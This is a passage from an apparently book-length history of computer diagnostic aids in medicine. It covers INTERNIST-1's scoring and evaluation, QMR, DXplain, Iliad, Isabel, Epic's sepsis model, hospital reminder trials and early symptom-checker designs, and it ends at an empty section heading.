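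In the example, the gap is only two points. Suppose the doctor reports spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin. This finding has an evoking strength of 2 for alcoholic hepatitis, which raises the hepatitis score to 19. It has an import of 3 and does not occur in the gallstone profile, so the gallstone score falls to −3. If blood tests do not settle the diagnosis, a liver sample might show two changes typical of alcoholic hepatitis, each with an evoking strength of 3 and an import of 4. Together they would add 40 points to the hepatitis score and subtract 40 from the gallstone score. The scores would then be 59 and −43, a lead of 102, and the program would conclude that the patient has alcoholic hepatitis.

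It then set aside the findings that the disease explained and repeated the process on the rest. Related diseases got a bonus of 20 points times the frequency of the link. Hepatic encephalopathy, the confusion that a failing liver can cause, has a link of frequency 2 with alcoholic hepatitis, so after a diagnosis of alcoholic hepatitis it started the next round with 40 extra points. The program stopped when no finding with an import above 2 remained unexplained. If it ran out of useful questions before one disease had a clear lead, it usually displayed the competitors in order and reported that it could not choose.

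Miller and colleagues reproduce the transcript of a real case, a woman over 55 with jaundice and fluid in the abdomen. The user typed in 50 findings she had and 15 she lacked. INTERNIST-1 considered two chronic liver diseases as competing explanations, asked a handful of questions and diagnosed chronic active hepatitis. It then used the links to diagnose the fluid and hepatic encephalopathy as consequences.

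### The 1982 test

To test the program, Miller and colleagues used a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each case, an invited expert proposes a diagnosis from the patient's history and test results, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The team chose the cases from 1969, a year they had never used while developing the program, and entered only the information available to the expert. They credited the program or the doctors with a correct diagnosis if they stated it firmly or ranked it first on an unresolved list.

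The team reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. The 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnosis, stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis, top of an unresolved list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

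The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), compared with 28 (65%) for the clinicians who had treated the patients and 35 (81%) for the discussants. Chance could easily explain the small gap between the program and the clinicians, but the discussants did much better than the program. The program named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, compared with 13 for each group of doctors. In seven instances it was right where the clinicians or the discussant had been wrong.

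This was a strong result for a program that only matched lists and added points, but the selection of cases favoured it. Miller and colleagues defended leaving out 23 cases by arguing that the program cannot find a disease it does not contain, and said that the missing diseases were no rarer or more complex than the others. That is fair as a test of the method, but a doctor with a baffling patient cannot know beforehand whether the disease is in the knowledge base, so the result does not show what to expect from the program in practice. The team estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Even at 75%, the chance that it contains all the diseases of a patient with three major diagnoses is only 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The program also had the advantage that doctors had already examined the patients and written up the cases, and that team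 members who knew its terms entered the findings.

Miller and colleagues wrote that such cases cannot validate a program for clinical use, and that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough to be used clinically.

### What went wrong

INTERNIST-1's most common fault, in six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program had settled on a disease, it used that disease to explain every finding on the disease's profile, and the profiles did not distinguish a disease's effects from its triggers. In one case, the patient had low blood potassium and hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help trigger encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for the cause of the low potassium. Instead, it counted the low potassium as explained by the encephalopathy and did not consider it further.

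The program handled interacting diseases poorly for a related reason. It worked on one group of competing diagnoses at a time and could use the links between diseases only after it had settled on one of them. It could not weigh several problems together, as a doctor does when a patient's heart, kidneys and liver are all failing. It also could not take back a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it.

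INTERNIST-1 had no general way to represent time. Miller illustrates this with two patients. One has pain around the navel that moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever, the classic course of appendicitis. The other has had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time and only later develops pain around the navel, which suggests Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. In INTERNIST-1 their lists of findings would differ only in that one included "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic". The team could write time into a particular finding, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before hepatitis, but could not do so for every sequence a doctor might need to describe.

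The program also could not represent how severe a finding was or how far a disease had spread, which accounted for two failures in the test. It could not reason about anatomy either. In one patient with an inflamed pancreas, it could not distinguish pressure on the stomach from the pancreas from pressure from the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer.

INTERNIST-1, like the Bayesian programs, had trouble with overlapping findings. People with a raised level of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the blood usually have it in the urine as well, and the program counted both. Under alcoholic hepatitis, each was worth 10 points. Jaundice and dark urine, which the same pigment causes, were worth four each, so the disease could score 28 points for what is largely a single fact. Miller and colleagues noted that this favoured the most common explanation for a set of findings. Myers noticed that diseases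 affecting the whole body also had an advantage, because their long profiles gave them more chances to score. The team had to split these diseases up, for instance by listing lupus of the kidney separately so that it would compete with other kidney diseases.

Pople planned to fix these faults with a successor, CADUCEUS, that would place intermediate states between diseases and findings. A single state such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism" would account for the blood and urine results together, and a disease could explain a finding only if the state that produces that finding was present. The plan required far more detailed profiles, including the timing and severity of each finding, which published studies rarely recorded. Myers remarked that he had already spent ten years on the knowledge base and did not have another hundred left in him. The project split in the mid-1980s. Pople continued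 with the new reasoning, while Miller and Myers kept the old knowledge base and changed what doctors could do with it.

### QMR, DXplain and Iliad

Every month Miller had to print several hundred pages of the knowledge base for Myers. When the IBM personal computer appeared, he wrote programs to show the contents on screen instead, and these grew into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a tool for doctors. By 1986 it covered 570 diseases, according to *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986). QMR still had the problem with time, but doctors could now use the evoking strengths and frequencies without running a full consultation.

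At the simplest level, QMR worked as an electronic textbook. A doctor could look up the most common findings in a disease, or the diseases most easily confused with gout. At the next level, it could take a few findings and suggest what would account for them. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves first. The first entry was a good suggestion, but the list was unmanageably long, so much depended on the doctor's ability to discard the rest. At the top level, the program analysed a whole case much as INTERNIST-1 had. The doctor could also name a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and which ones nobody had checked yet.

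The Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital began work on DXplain in 1984 with the encouragement of the American Medical Association. The hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease* reports that the program covered about 500 diseases at its release in 1986 and about 2,000 a year later, when doctors across the United States could reach it by telephone line. It has since grown to more than 2,400 diseases, with an average of 53 findings each. Its scoring resembles that of INTERNIST-1. Each pairing of disease and finding has a frequency and an evoking strength, and each finding has an importance. Edward Hoffer, one of DXplain's designers, told the magazine Proto (2015) that the frequencies and evoking strengths run from one to nine.

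DXplain also rates each disease on two scales that INTERNIST-1 did not have. One is a rough measure of how common the disease is, from very common to very rare, and the other reflects how much harm would follow if nobody considered it. Hoffer explained that when two diseases are closely matched, the more life-threatening one ranks higher. This helps keep a disease like aortic dissection from ending up at the bottom of the list. It also means that dangerous but unlikely diseases will more often appear near the top for patients who do not have them.

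For each disease on its list, DXplain shows the findings that justify considering it, any findings that would be unusual in it, and the further information that would help to decide. INTERNIST-1 had printed the findings it was using and those it was setting aside, but only for its current leading diagnosis. A doctor using DXplain can see, for example, that the disease at the top fits four findings and conflicts with a fifth, and can judge whether the fifth matters. This should offer some protection against automation bias, but only to doctors who read the evidence as well as the disease names. DXplain stayed in use longer than QMR, and researchers have since compared it with language models.

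Iliad came from the University of Utah, where Homer Warner had led the group that applied Bayes' theorem to congenital heart disease in 1961. *The Iliad Program* (Warner, 1992) describes software that covered 650 diseases in ten specialties of internal medicine and calculated actual probabilities. For each finding, it stored the two frequencies that make up the likelihood ratio. It also used the local frequency of each disease, so a hospital could supply its own pre-test odds, as users of the Leeds program had needed to do.

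Iliad's main innovation was grouping overlapping findings into clusters. Yu, Haug and colleagues explain in *Clustered knowledge representation* that each cluster holds findings that depend on one another and often corresponds to a process in the body. The cluster for low blood oxygen, for example, is true if the patient has bluish skin or a low reading on a blood test, and it counts once even if both are present. In the appendicitis example, a cluster that requires both guarding and rebound tenderness would enter the calculation once, with the correct joint ratio of about 3.3. The method works as long as somebody has spotted the overlap. Iliad's developers relied on specialists to find such problems, and by 1992 they had held more than 7,500 one-hour sessions with them. A specialist would type in combinations of findings and see whether the resulting probability looked too high or too low.

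Iliad could also recommend the next question or test by estimating which would give the most information for the least money. Like QMR, it had a mode in which the doctor proposed a diagnosis and the program asked for the findings that would confirm it or rule it out. It was used mainly for teaching. Utah's chairman of medicine had asked for a learning tool for medical students, and 30 other medical schools had adopted it by 1992.

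### The case against the oracle

The change from INTERNIST-1 to QMR involved a different view of what diagnostic software is for. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for an answer. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that early developers had adopted too ambitious a model, which had helped keep doctors from accepting their programs. Fred Masarie, a doctor who had trained in surgery, wrote QMR with Miller, and the two drew on their own change of mind since the 1970s.

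The time and effort a consultation took were part of the reasoning. Miller estimated that an INTERNIST-1 consultation lasted 60 to 90 minutes, in which the doctor translated the case into the program's controlled vocabulary, the fixed list of terms in which it accepted findings, and then watched it work. An INTERNIST-1 user had to type "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT" in full, whereas QMR would recognise "PAI ABD RUQ". Most doctors with a hard case are also stuck only on a particular point, such as whether a disease they suspect could produce an odd test result, so much of a full consultation is unnecessary for them.

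Miller also thought that the model misdescribed diagnosis as matching a name to a list of findings at one moment, when a diagnosis also considers the patient's life before the illness, how the illness has developed, and sometimes how it responds to treatment. The doctor has access to all of this and the program to very little, so QMR's designers treated an intelligent user as the most important part of the system. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* likewise describes the redesign as a move to a more interactive approach that the user controls.

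This gives up part of what Myers had set out to do. He worried about diseases that the doctor never considers, and a tool that answers a doctor's questions helps least when the doctor does not know there is a question to ask. Pople made a similar point about people who form an idea of the problem early and then hold on to it against the evidence. In a 2013 study, doctors were right about 55% of the time on fairly simple written cases and 6% of the time on difficult ones, yet their confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten. Hoffer, who also rejected the word "oracle" and compared DXplain to a stethoscope, asked in Proto why doctors who are sure of themselves would consult a program. He hoped to have DXplain run in the background of the patient's electronic record and alert them.

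The Greek Oracle argument is only partly convincing as an explanation of why doctors had not adopted these programs. Hardly any doctors could use INTERNIST-1, because running a case required an account on a research computer at Stanford that depended on a federal grant. The later programs gave doctors much more control and still met resistance. When eight doctors in southern Utah tried Iliad for a few weeks, most found it interesting but too slow for everyday practice. Warner's team responded by simplifying data entry and adding the mode in which doctors start from their own diagnosis. All the programs required someone to describe the patient using terms from a list.

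Doctors also needed training to use QMR. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, its developers found that capable doctors could not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. The doctors had to sit with an experienced user and work on problems of their own. Masarie left the university in 1990 and formed a company to sell the program, which a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation bought a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and Miller suspects that the program's buyers never got enough of that training.

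## Independent tests, hospital alerts and low use by doctors, 1994 to 2021

By the early 1990s doctors could buy or subscribe to several programs that covered general medicine, but researchers had done little to check them, and developers had often picked and entered the test cases themselves. Independent tests followed, first of the programs alone and then of doctors using them. Over the same years hospitals moved their records onto computers, and software began to give doctors advice they had not requested.

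### Four programs and 105 difficult cases

In June 1994 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, in which Berner, Webster and colleagues compared DXplain, Iliad, QMR and a fourth commercial program, Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, all from actual patients. The researchers entered each case into each program using the vocabulary its developer supplied, then compared the program's ranked list of diagnoses with one the experts had drawn up.

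Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases. The experts considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant, so a list of 20 diseases would include four to seven worth considering, and the doctor would have to work out which. On average, each program also left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each one suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but judged relevant when they saw them. Myers had hoped for this kind of help when he started INTERNIST-1, and here the programs gave it to specialists who had chosen the cases themselves.

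No program came first on every measure. In an editorial in the same issue, Jerome Kassirer gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for doctors who can use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, but a doctor who can reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones probably needs the list less. The study could not show how many doctors can do this, because it scored the programs' lists and not how doctors would use them.

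### What doctors did with the advice

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two diagnostic programs with 216 doctors and students at three American academic medical centres, none of which had helped to develop the programs. A third were faculty physicians in internal medicine, a third were senior residents (doctors in the later years of specialist training) and a third were final-year medical students. Half of each group used Iliad, which by then covered 920 diseases, and half used QMR, which covered 623.

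After some training, each participant diagnosed nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Participants first wrote an ordered list of diagnoses unaided, then consulted the program and wrote a second list. The researchers lost one person's data, which left 1,935 consultations. Researchers later reused the 36 cases to test language models.

| | Correct diagnosis on the second list | Not on the second list |
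|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the first list | 647 | 117 |
| Not on the first list | 232 | 939 |

The share of participants' lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% before the consultation to 45.4% after it. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 12% of consultations and dropped it in 6%. Those who already had it on their list removed it 15% of the time, and those who lacked it found it 20% of the time. In almost half of all consultations, it was on neither list.

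Students gained more than residents and faculty, though the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. QMR improved the researchers' score for the quality of the whole list more than twice as much as Iliad did, even though QMR covered fewer diseases. Nobody reconsidered a case without a program, so some of the gains and losses may have come from thinking about a hard case a second time.

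Participants spent about eight minutes on a case unaided and another 22 minutes consulting the software. Few doctors on a busy ward would spend that extra time for a net gain of one correct diagnosis in 17 cases.

### Isabel and the move to free text

Work began in 1999 on Isabel, a web-based program that covered children's diseases at first and added adult ones in 2006. Its developers intended it for routine cases. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) argue that earlier programs were built to solve baffling cases, which are rare, although doctors also overlook important diagnoses in routine cases when they are short of time. A program for routine cases has to be quick, and entering findings in a controlled vocabulary often took more than 15 minutes, so Isabel let the doctor type a description in ordinary words.

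INTERNIST-1 and its successors relied on numbers that linked each finding to each disease. Isabel instead searched written descriptions of more than 5,000 diseases for text that matched what the doctor had typed. Adding a disease required only a new description, with no evoking strengths to estimate. The tradeoff was that Isabel did not rank its suggestions by probability. It showed ten at a time, and a doctor could not tell from the list whether the first was much likelier than the tenth.

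In an early test, one of the developers typed in the main findings from 99 invented cases and 100 real ones, and the final diagnosis was among Isabel's suggestions in 95% of them. Ramnarayan and colleagues then tested it with other users. Two of the eight researchers worked for the company that sold Isabel. They recruited 76 paediatricians and medical students and gave each up to 12 short easy and hard cases from a set of 24 based on children seen in emergency departments. Participants typed in the findings they thought mattered and recorded their diagnoses, tests and treatments. They then saw Isabel's suggestions and could revise their answers, but could not reread the case.

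Two consultant paediatricians decided which diagnoses a safe assessment of each case had to include. For one case, they chose a cold or similar illness and an infection of the brain or its lining. Participants left out at least one required diagnosis in an average of 5.5 of their 12 cases before seeing Isabel's suggestions and 5.0 afterwards. In one consultation in eight, they added at least one important diagnosis that they had missed. The share of lists with the most likely diagnosis rose from 67.5% to 74.7%, and no participant dropped it after seeing the suggestions. Reading the suggestions and revising the answers took a median of one minute.

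These results are better than those of Iliad and QMR in 1999, but the two studies differ in more than the software. The paediatric cases included easy ones, and participants far more often had the most likely diagnosis on their list before using the program. With Isabel, the average list grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the number of irrelevant ones doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. In 44 of the 751 consultations, the participant deleted an important test after using the program. Some participants also ignored good suggestions. In the case of the child with an apparent cold, one doctor had left out the brain infection and did not add it after seeing it among Isabel's suggestions.

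### Did free text make the lists better?

Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, compared Isabel with programs of the older kind. They found 23 candidates and kept the four that met their criteria, which included covering general medicine and producing a list of diagnoses instead of articles. Medical students entered the findings of 20 cases, taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a self-assessment course for doctors. The researchers scored each result from one to five, where five meant that the exact diagnosis was on the list. Isabel, a text search, and DXplain, which relied on more than 20 years of curated numbers, both averaged 3.45. Diagnosis Pro averaged 2.65 and PEPID 1.70. With only 20 cases, the margins of error were wide, and those of the top three programs overlapped.

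In a 2016 meta-analysis by Riches and colleagues, the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the program's list in 70% of cases across 38 sets of results. The figures differed greatly between programs, and they seem at first to favour Isabel much more strongly.

| Program | Cases with the correct diagnosis on the list | Average length of list | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel | 89% | 13 to 30 | Under 1 minute to 6 minutes |
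| Meditel | 81% | 41 to 47 | 22 minutes |
| DXplain | 68% | not given | 30 minutes |
| QMR | 64% | 49 | Up to 240 minutes |
| Iliad | 62% | not given | not given |

Isabel leads DXplain by 21 percentage points in this table, but the two programs tied when Bond and colleagues gave them the same cases. The lead is probably due to researchers testing them on different patients. Several of the Isabel studies came from Ramnarayan's group and used children's cases, while most tests of the older programs used difficult cases from adult medicine. Riches and colleagues found that generators do worse on complex cases and on patients with more than one disease. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, a later pilot study of Isabel and a program called Memem7, also found that the choice of cases matters. The generators differed markedly once the researchers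 went beyond the published case reports that most tests rely on. Isabel's advantage in speed and length of list is easier to believe because the differences are so large.

Riches and colleagues had serious doubts about the studies behind their average. Individual results ranged from 25% to 98%, and they attributed 97% of the variation to differences between the studies rather than chance. Many researchers had selected cases in ways that could favour the software, and some had funding from its manufacturer. Of the 28 studies in the main analysis, 21 had no comparison group, so they could not show whether a doctor would have done just as well. In the other seven, the programs did not outperform clinicians by a statistically significant margin. Five studies tested clinicians before and after they consulted a program. Together, these showed a small improvement, which Riches and colleagues thought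 might not matter in practice.

### A trial on real patients

In 2022, a Swiss team began the first randomised trial of a generator's effect on diagnostic errors in emergency medicine. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, chose Isabel because of its 89% in the meta-analysis. Four emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel, in random order. The researchers enrolled 1,218 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, and analysed results for 1,204. They excluded chest pain because hospitals already have well-defined procedures for it, and they expected a list of possible diagnoses to help most where such procedures are lacking.

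Low use could have spoiled the trial, so the researchers required doctors to consult Isabel. Nurses entered the patient's details and main symptom in advance, and reminded doctors to use it, at least twice if necessary. The doctor added the other findings after questioning and examining the patient. Doctors skipped Isabel for only 40 patients.

The main outcome was whether a patient had any of several signs that the diagnosis might have been poor: death, unplanned medical care or a different diagnosis within 14 days, or transfer from a ward to intensive care within a day. This happened to 18% of patients in both the Isabel periods and the others. The diagnosis changed for 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unplanned care within a week was more common with Isabel, at 10% against 7%, but the study compared so many outcomes that this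 may also be due to chance. Doctors recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients with Isabel and 78% without it, so a tool meant to broaden the list of possible diagnoses had no visible effect on the list doctors recorded at the end of the visit.

The warning signs were a crude measure, because specialists who reviewed a sample of records found a missed chance to diagnose correctly in only 54% of the patients who had one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Every trainee also discussed each patient with a senior doctor, who may have caught some of the errors that Isabel would have prevented.

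Hautz and colleagues also offer an explanation that applies to nearly all of the earlier tests. Written cases can only reveal mistakes of reasoning. Doctors in an emergency department see several patients at once, are often interrupted and collect the facts bit by bit. They can't enter a symptom that nobody asked about or a sign that nobody noticed. Two earlier randomised trials outside hospital had similar results. One, in Belgium, gave 280 general practitioners software that suggested laboratory tests and found no difference in diagnostic errors among 10,663 patients. In the other, a program called Problem-Knowledge Couplers did not significantly improve the quality of care.

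### Why doctors rarely used the programs

In ordinary practice, without reminders, most doctors did not use diagnostic programs regularly. Ramnarayan's group recruited its paediatricians from registered Isabel users, yet only six of the 76 participants, including the students, had been using it every week. In another study, clinicians had open access to Isabel, and 7.9% reported using it more than once a week. When one academic health system made VisualDx, another differential diagnosis generator, available to all its staff in 2012, they opened it about 16 times a day in total.

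Slow data entry is the most obvious cause of the low use, and the times in the table above support it. Twenty or 30 minutes with a program is longer than many doctors spend with the patient. But slow entry cannot be the only cause, because use stayed low after Isabel had cut the time to a few minutes.

Different people also describe the same patient differently, and so get different lists. Ramnarayan and colleagues printed what five participants typed about the same six-week-old boy, who was feeding badly and breathing fast and had a heart murmur and an enlarged liver. The most likely cause was a hole between the lower chambers of his heart. One participant entered only poor feeding, weight loss, the murmur and a misspelt word for fast breathing, and left out the enlarged liver. Only one of the five mentioned his anaemia, and another reported a high platelet count, although it was normal.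 Free text makes this variation easier because it accepts any wording, but a controlled vocabulary does not prevent it, since the doctor still decides which findings to enter.

The effect of this on accuracy is less clear. In a study of QMR summarised by the blog Real Psychiatry, two doctors separately entered the same 154 cases. The correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions in 40% of cases for one doctor and 36% for the other, a difference that chance could explain. Users with similar totals can still get different answers for a particular patient, but on these figures the program's low accuracy was a bigger problem than disagreement between its users. The study concluded that both rates were too low for clinical use.

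Overconfidence may matter more than either. Eta Berner, who had led the 1994 test, reviewed the research on diagnostic error with a colleague in 2008. HealthDay's *Doctors Overestimate Ability to Make Right Diagnosis* reports their conclusion that doctors underuse automated checks because they are too sure of their own diagnoses. Doctors who feel uncertain tend to ask a specialist, so most errors happen when they feel sure. In the paediatric study, which fits this account, participants left out important diagnoses slightly more often in easy cases than in hard ones, and the consultants, the most senior group, did so in about five of their 12 cases.

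Most generators also ran separately from the patient's record, so they could not offer help at the right moment. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports an online trial of when to offer suggestions, in which 297 general practitioners each diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses as soon as they knew the reason for the visit, before asking any questions. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw which others they could not yet rule out. A third had no help. The early list raised accuracy by six percentage points compared with no help, but the late one made no detectable difference.

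A generator that needs the findings first will usually produce its list late. The researchers told the Swiss doctors to consult Isabel straight after examining the patient, but even then the doctors may already have made up their minds. Hautz and colleagues leave open whether consulting it earlier would have worked better. To make suggestions before the doctor has typed anything, a program has to read the patient's record.

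### Alerts inside the record

Putting advice into the patient's electronic record removes several of these obstacles. The software already has the patient's age, drugs and test results, and it can interrupt a doctor who doesn't think they need help. Hospitals did this first with warnings about prescriptions, such as an alert that the patient is allergic to a prescribed drug.

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors at American outpatient clinics overrode about half of such alerts, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians who see mostly unhelpful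 warnings learn to ignore even the useful ones, a habit known as alert fatigue.

A prescription alert only has to compare two entries in a patient's record. Predicting a disease is much harder, as hospitals found with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to miss. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, offered its customers a model that calculated a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes from data already in the record. The company had developed it on about 405,000 patient visits at three health organisations. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although little independent evidence on its performance had been published.

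Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

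At a score of six, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Alerts were about twice as common in patients with sepsis as in the others, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from about 7% to 12%. Some of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had already received antibiotics. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not treated them in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

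Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from which scores were counted. The Michigan researchers used only the scores from before sepsis began. When they also included scores from the three hours afterwards, the result rose to 0.80, in line with Epic's. By that time clinicians have often ordered tests and drugs, and those orders are in the record that the model uses. A high score may therefore partly reflect the clinicians' own suspicion, in which case it is of little use to them as a warning.

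Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients before relying on it. Changing the alert threshold trades false alarms against missed patients, but it doesn't change the area under the curve. Refitting the model to local data might improve it. The Leeds program had needed something similar 40 years earlier, when it moved to hospitals that had different patients and recorded their cases differently.

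### Reminders that changed care

Some interruptions did work, and the best evidence comes from randomised trials. In *A Computerized Reminder System to Increase the Use of Preventive Care for Hospitalized Patients* (Dexter, Perkins and colleagues, 2001), a hospital's computer reminded doctors when a patient was due for certain vaccines or preventive drugs. Among eligible patients, orders for the pneumonia vaccine rose from 0.8% to 35.8%, and for the flu vaccine from 1.0% to 51.4%.

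Kucher, Koo and colleagues (2005), in *Electronic Alerts to Prevent Venous Thromboembolism among Hospitalized Patients*, also measured what happened to the patients. A computer at a Boston hospital searched the records for people at high risk of a blood clot in a vein who were not receiving preventive treatment. It found 2,506 and alerted the doctors of a randomly chosen half. Doctors then ordered preventive treatment for 33.5% of the patients in the alert group, compared with 14.5% of the others. Within 90 days, 4.9% of the alert group had a clot in a deep vein or the lungs, compared with 8.2% of the others. The alerts therefore prevented about two in five clots, even though doctors did not act on two-thirds of the alerts.

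Gains on this scale are unusual. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, combined 122 trials of many kinds of decision support and found that it raised the share of patients receiving recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Diagnostic support has done best when it covers a narrow range of conditions. Hautz and colleagues cite a review of earlier reviews in which decision support systems, mostly for single diseases, improved diagnoses by about 10%.

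The successful reminders had an easier task than a differential diagnosis generator or a sepsis model. They relied on facts already in the record in a form a computer could use, such as age, recent surgery or a missing vaccination, and each recommended one specific action that the doctor could take immediately. A missed diagnosis often depends on how a pain began or how ill the patient looks, which clinicians record in free-text notes, if at all. Software could make little use of those notes until language models could process them, and researchers then began to test alerts that these models generated.

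## Symptom checkers for the public, 1990s to 2023

Symptom checkers, whose users have no medical training, owe less to INTERNIST-1 than to the advice that nurses gave over the telephone.

### From the telephone to the app

Nurses who take patients' calls can't examine the caller, so clinics gave them a written protocol for each common complaint. With a protocol for fever in a child, a nurse might first ask about signs of an emergency, such as the child being hard to wake, and stop there if the parent reported one. Later questions separated children who needed a doctor from those who could stay at home. These protocols sort callers by urgency without naming a disease.

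In 1998, England's National Health Service (NHS) opened NHS Direct, a telephone line led by nurses who worked through questions on a computer screen. Its replacement, NHS 111, relies mainly on call handlers who are not clinicians. NHS 111 took more than 1.27 million calls in September 2018, according to NHS figures quoted by Chambers et al. (2019). Handlers sent an ambulance for 13.2% of the calls, and advised callers to go to the emergency department in 9.5% and to primary care in 58.7%.

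Once software chose the questions, patients could answer them without a nurse. Websites offered this from the late 1990s and phone apps about a decade later, and many also listed possible diagnoses. By 2015 one app, iTriage, claimed 50 million users a year. In the editorial *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, Wyatt (2015) included people too shy to telephone or too frail to reach a walk-in centre among those who might gain most. He also cited a 1976 study in which people were more honest with a computer than with a doctor about how much they drank.

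### A tree of questions

The simplest design is a decision tree, in which each answer leads to a fixed next question and each path ends in a piece of advice. Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016), in *Sorting out symptoms*, explain why a complete tree is impractical. They wanted a session to take one or two minutes, or about 10 to 12 questions. Twelve questions with three answers each produce 531,441 paths, and someone would have to write and check the advice for all of them.

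Their program, babylon check, used a series of small trees instead. Some answers, alone or in combination, were red flags that led straight to advice to go to hospital. Others added or subtracted points from a score for how worrying the symptoms were, and the score determined whether the program recommended a doctor, a pharmacist or care at home. The program then showed the most urgent advice that the answers had triggered. As with MYCIN's rules, a doctor who disagreed could find the answer or rule responsible and change it.

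The weakness of a tree is that one wrong turn can hide all the questions that matter. Take an invented patient, a 61-year-old woman who is having a heart attack. She has a heavy pressure behind her breastbone, an aching left arm and a cold sweat, and she feels sick. A simplified tree might take her through these steps:

1. "Do you have chest pain?" She thinks of what she feels as pressure, not pain, and answers no. A yes would have led to questions about sweating and pain in the arm, and then to an ambulance.
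2. "Do you feel sick?" Yes. The program moves to its questions about the stomach.
3. "Have you vomited blood, or do you have severe pain in your abdomen?" No.
4. "Have you felt like this for more than two days?" No.
5. The program suggests a remedy for indigestion and a visit to the doctor if it persists.

She answered every question truthfully as she understood it. The questions about the stomach were sensible for someone with an upset stomach, but none of them could lead back to questions about the heart. Asking about "pain, pressure or tightness" would have prevented the error, as would asking everyone about sweating. A telephone nurse might have heard the word "pressure" and asked different questions.

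### A model that picks the next question

The other main design works more like the Leeds program. It starts with the probability of each disease for someone of the user's age and sex, then revises these probabilities after each answer. Like Iliad, it also chooses the next question by which answer should do most to confirm or rule out the leading diseases.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the woman has a 5% chance of a heart attack and a 95% chance of indigestion, and that 20% of people with a heart attack would answer no to the question about chest pain, compared with 60% of those with indigestion. Her "no" has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the probability of a heart attack to under 2%. If she then reports sweating (ratio 6) and an aching arm (ratio 5), the probability rises to 34%, compared with 76% if she had answered yes to the first question. Either figure justifies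 an ambulance, so the badly worded question makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't rule out the diagnosis. The danger is that the model stops before asking about the other symptoms, because after her first answer the probability of indigestion is 98%.

Ada, a checker from a Berlin company, uses this design, and so did the system that Babylon built to succeed babylon check. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Babylon model. Doctors drew the links between diseases, symptoms and risk factors. The starting probabilities came from disease statistics where these existed, but doctors estimated how often each symptom occurs in each disease. Estimates of this kind had made the Leeds program worse. The system also kept fixed rules for red flags, so it was partly a tree.

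### The 2015 audit

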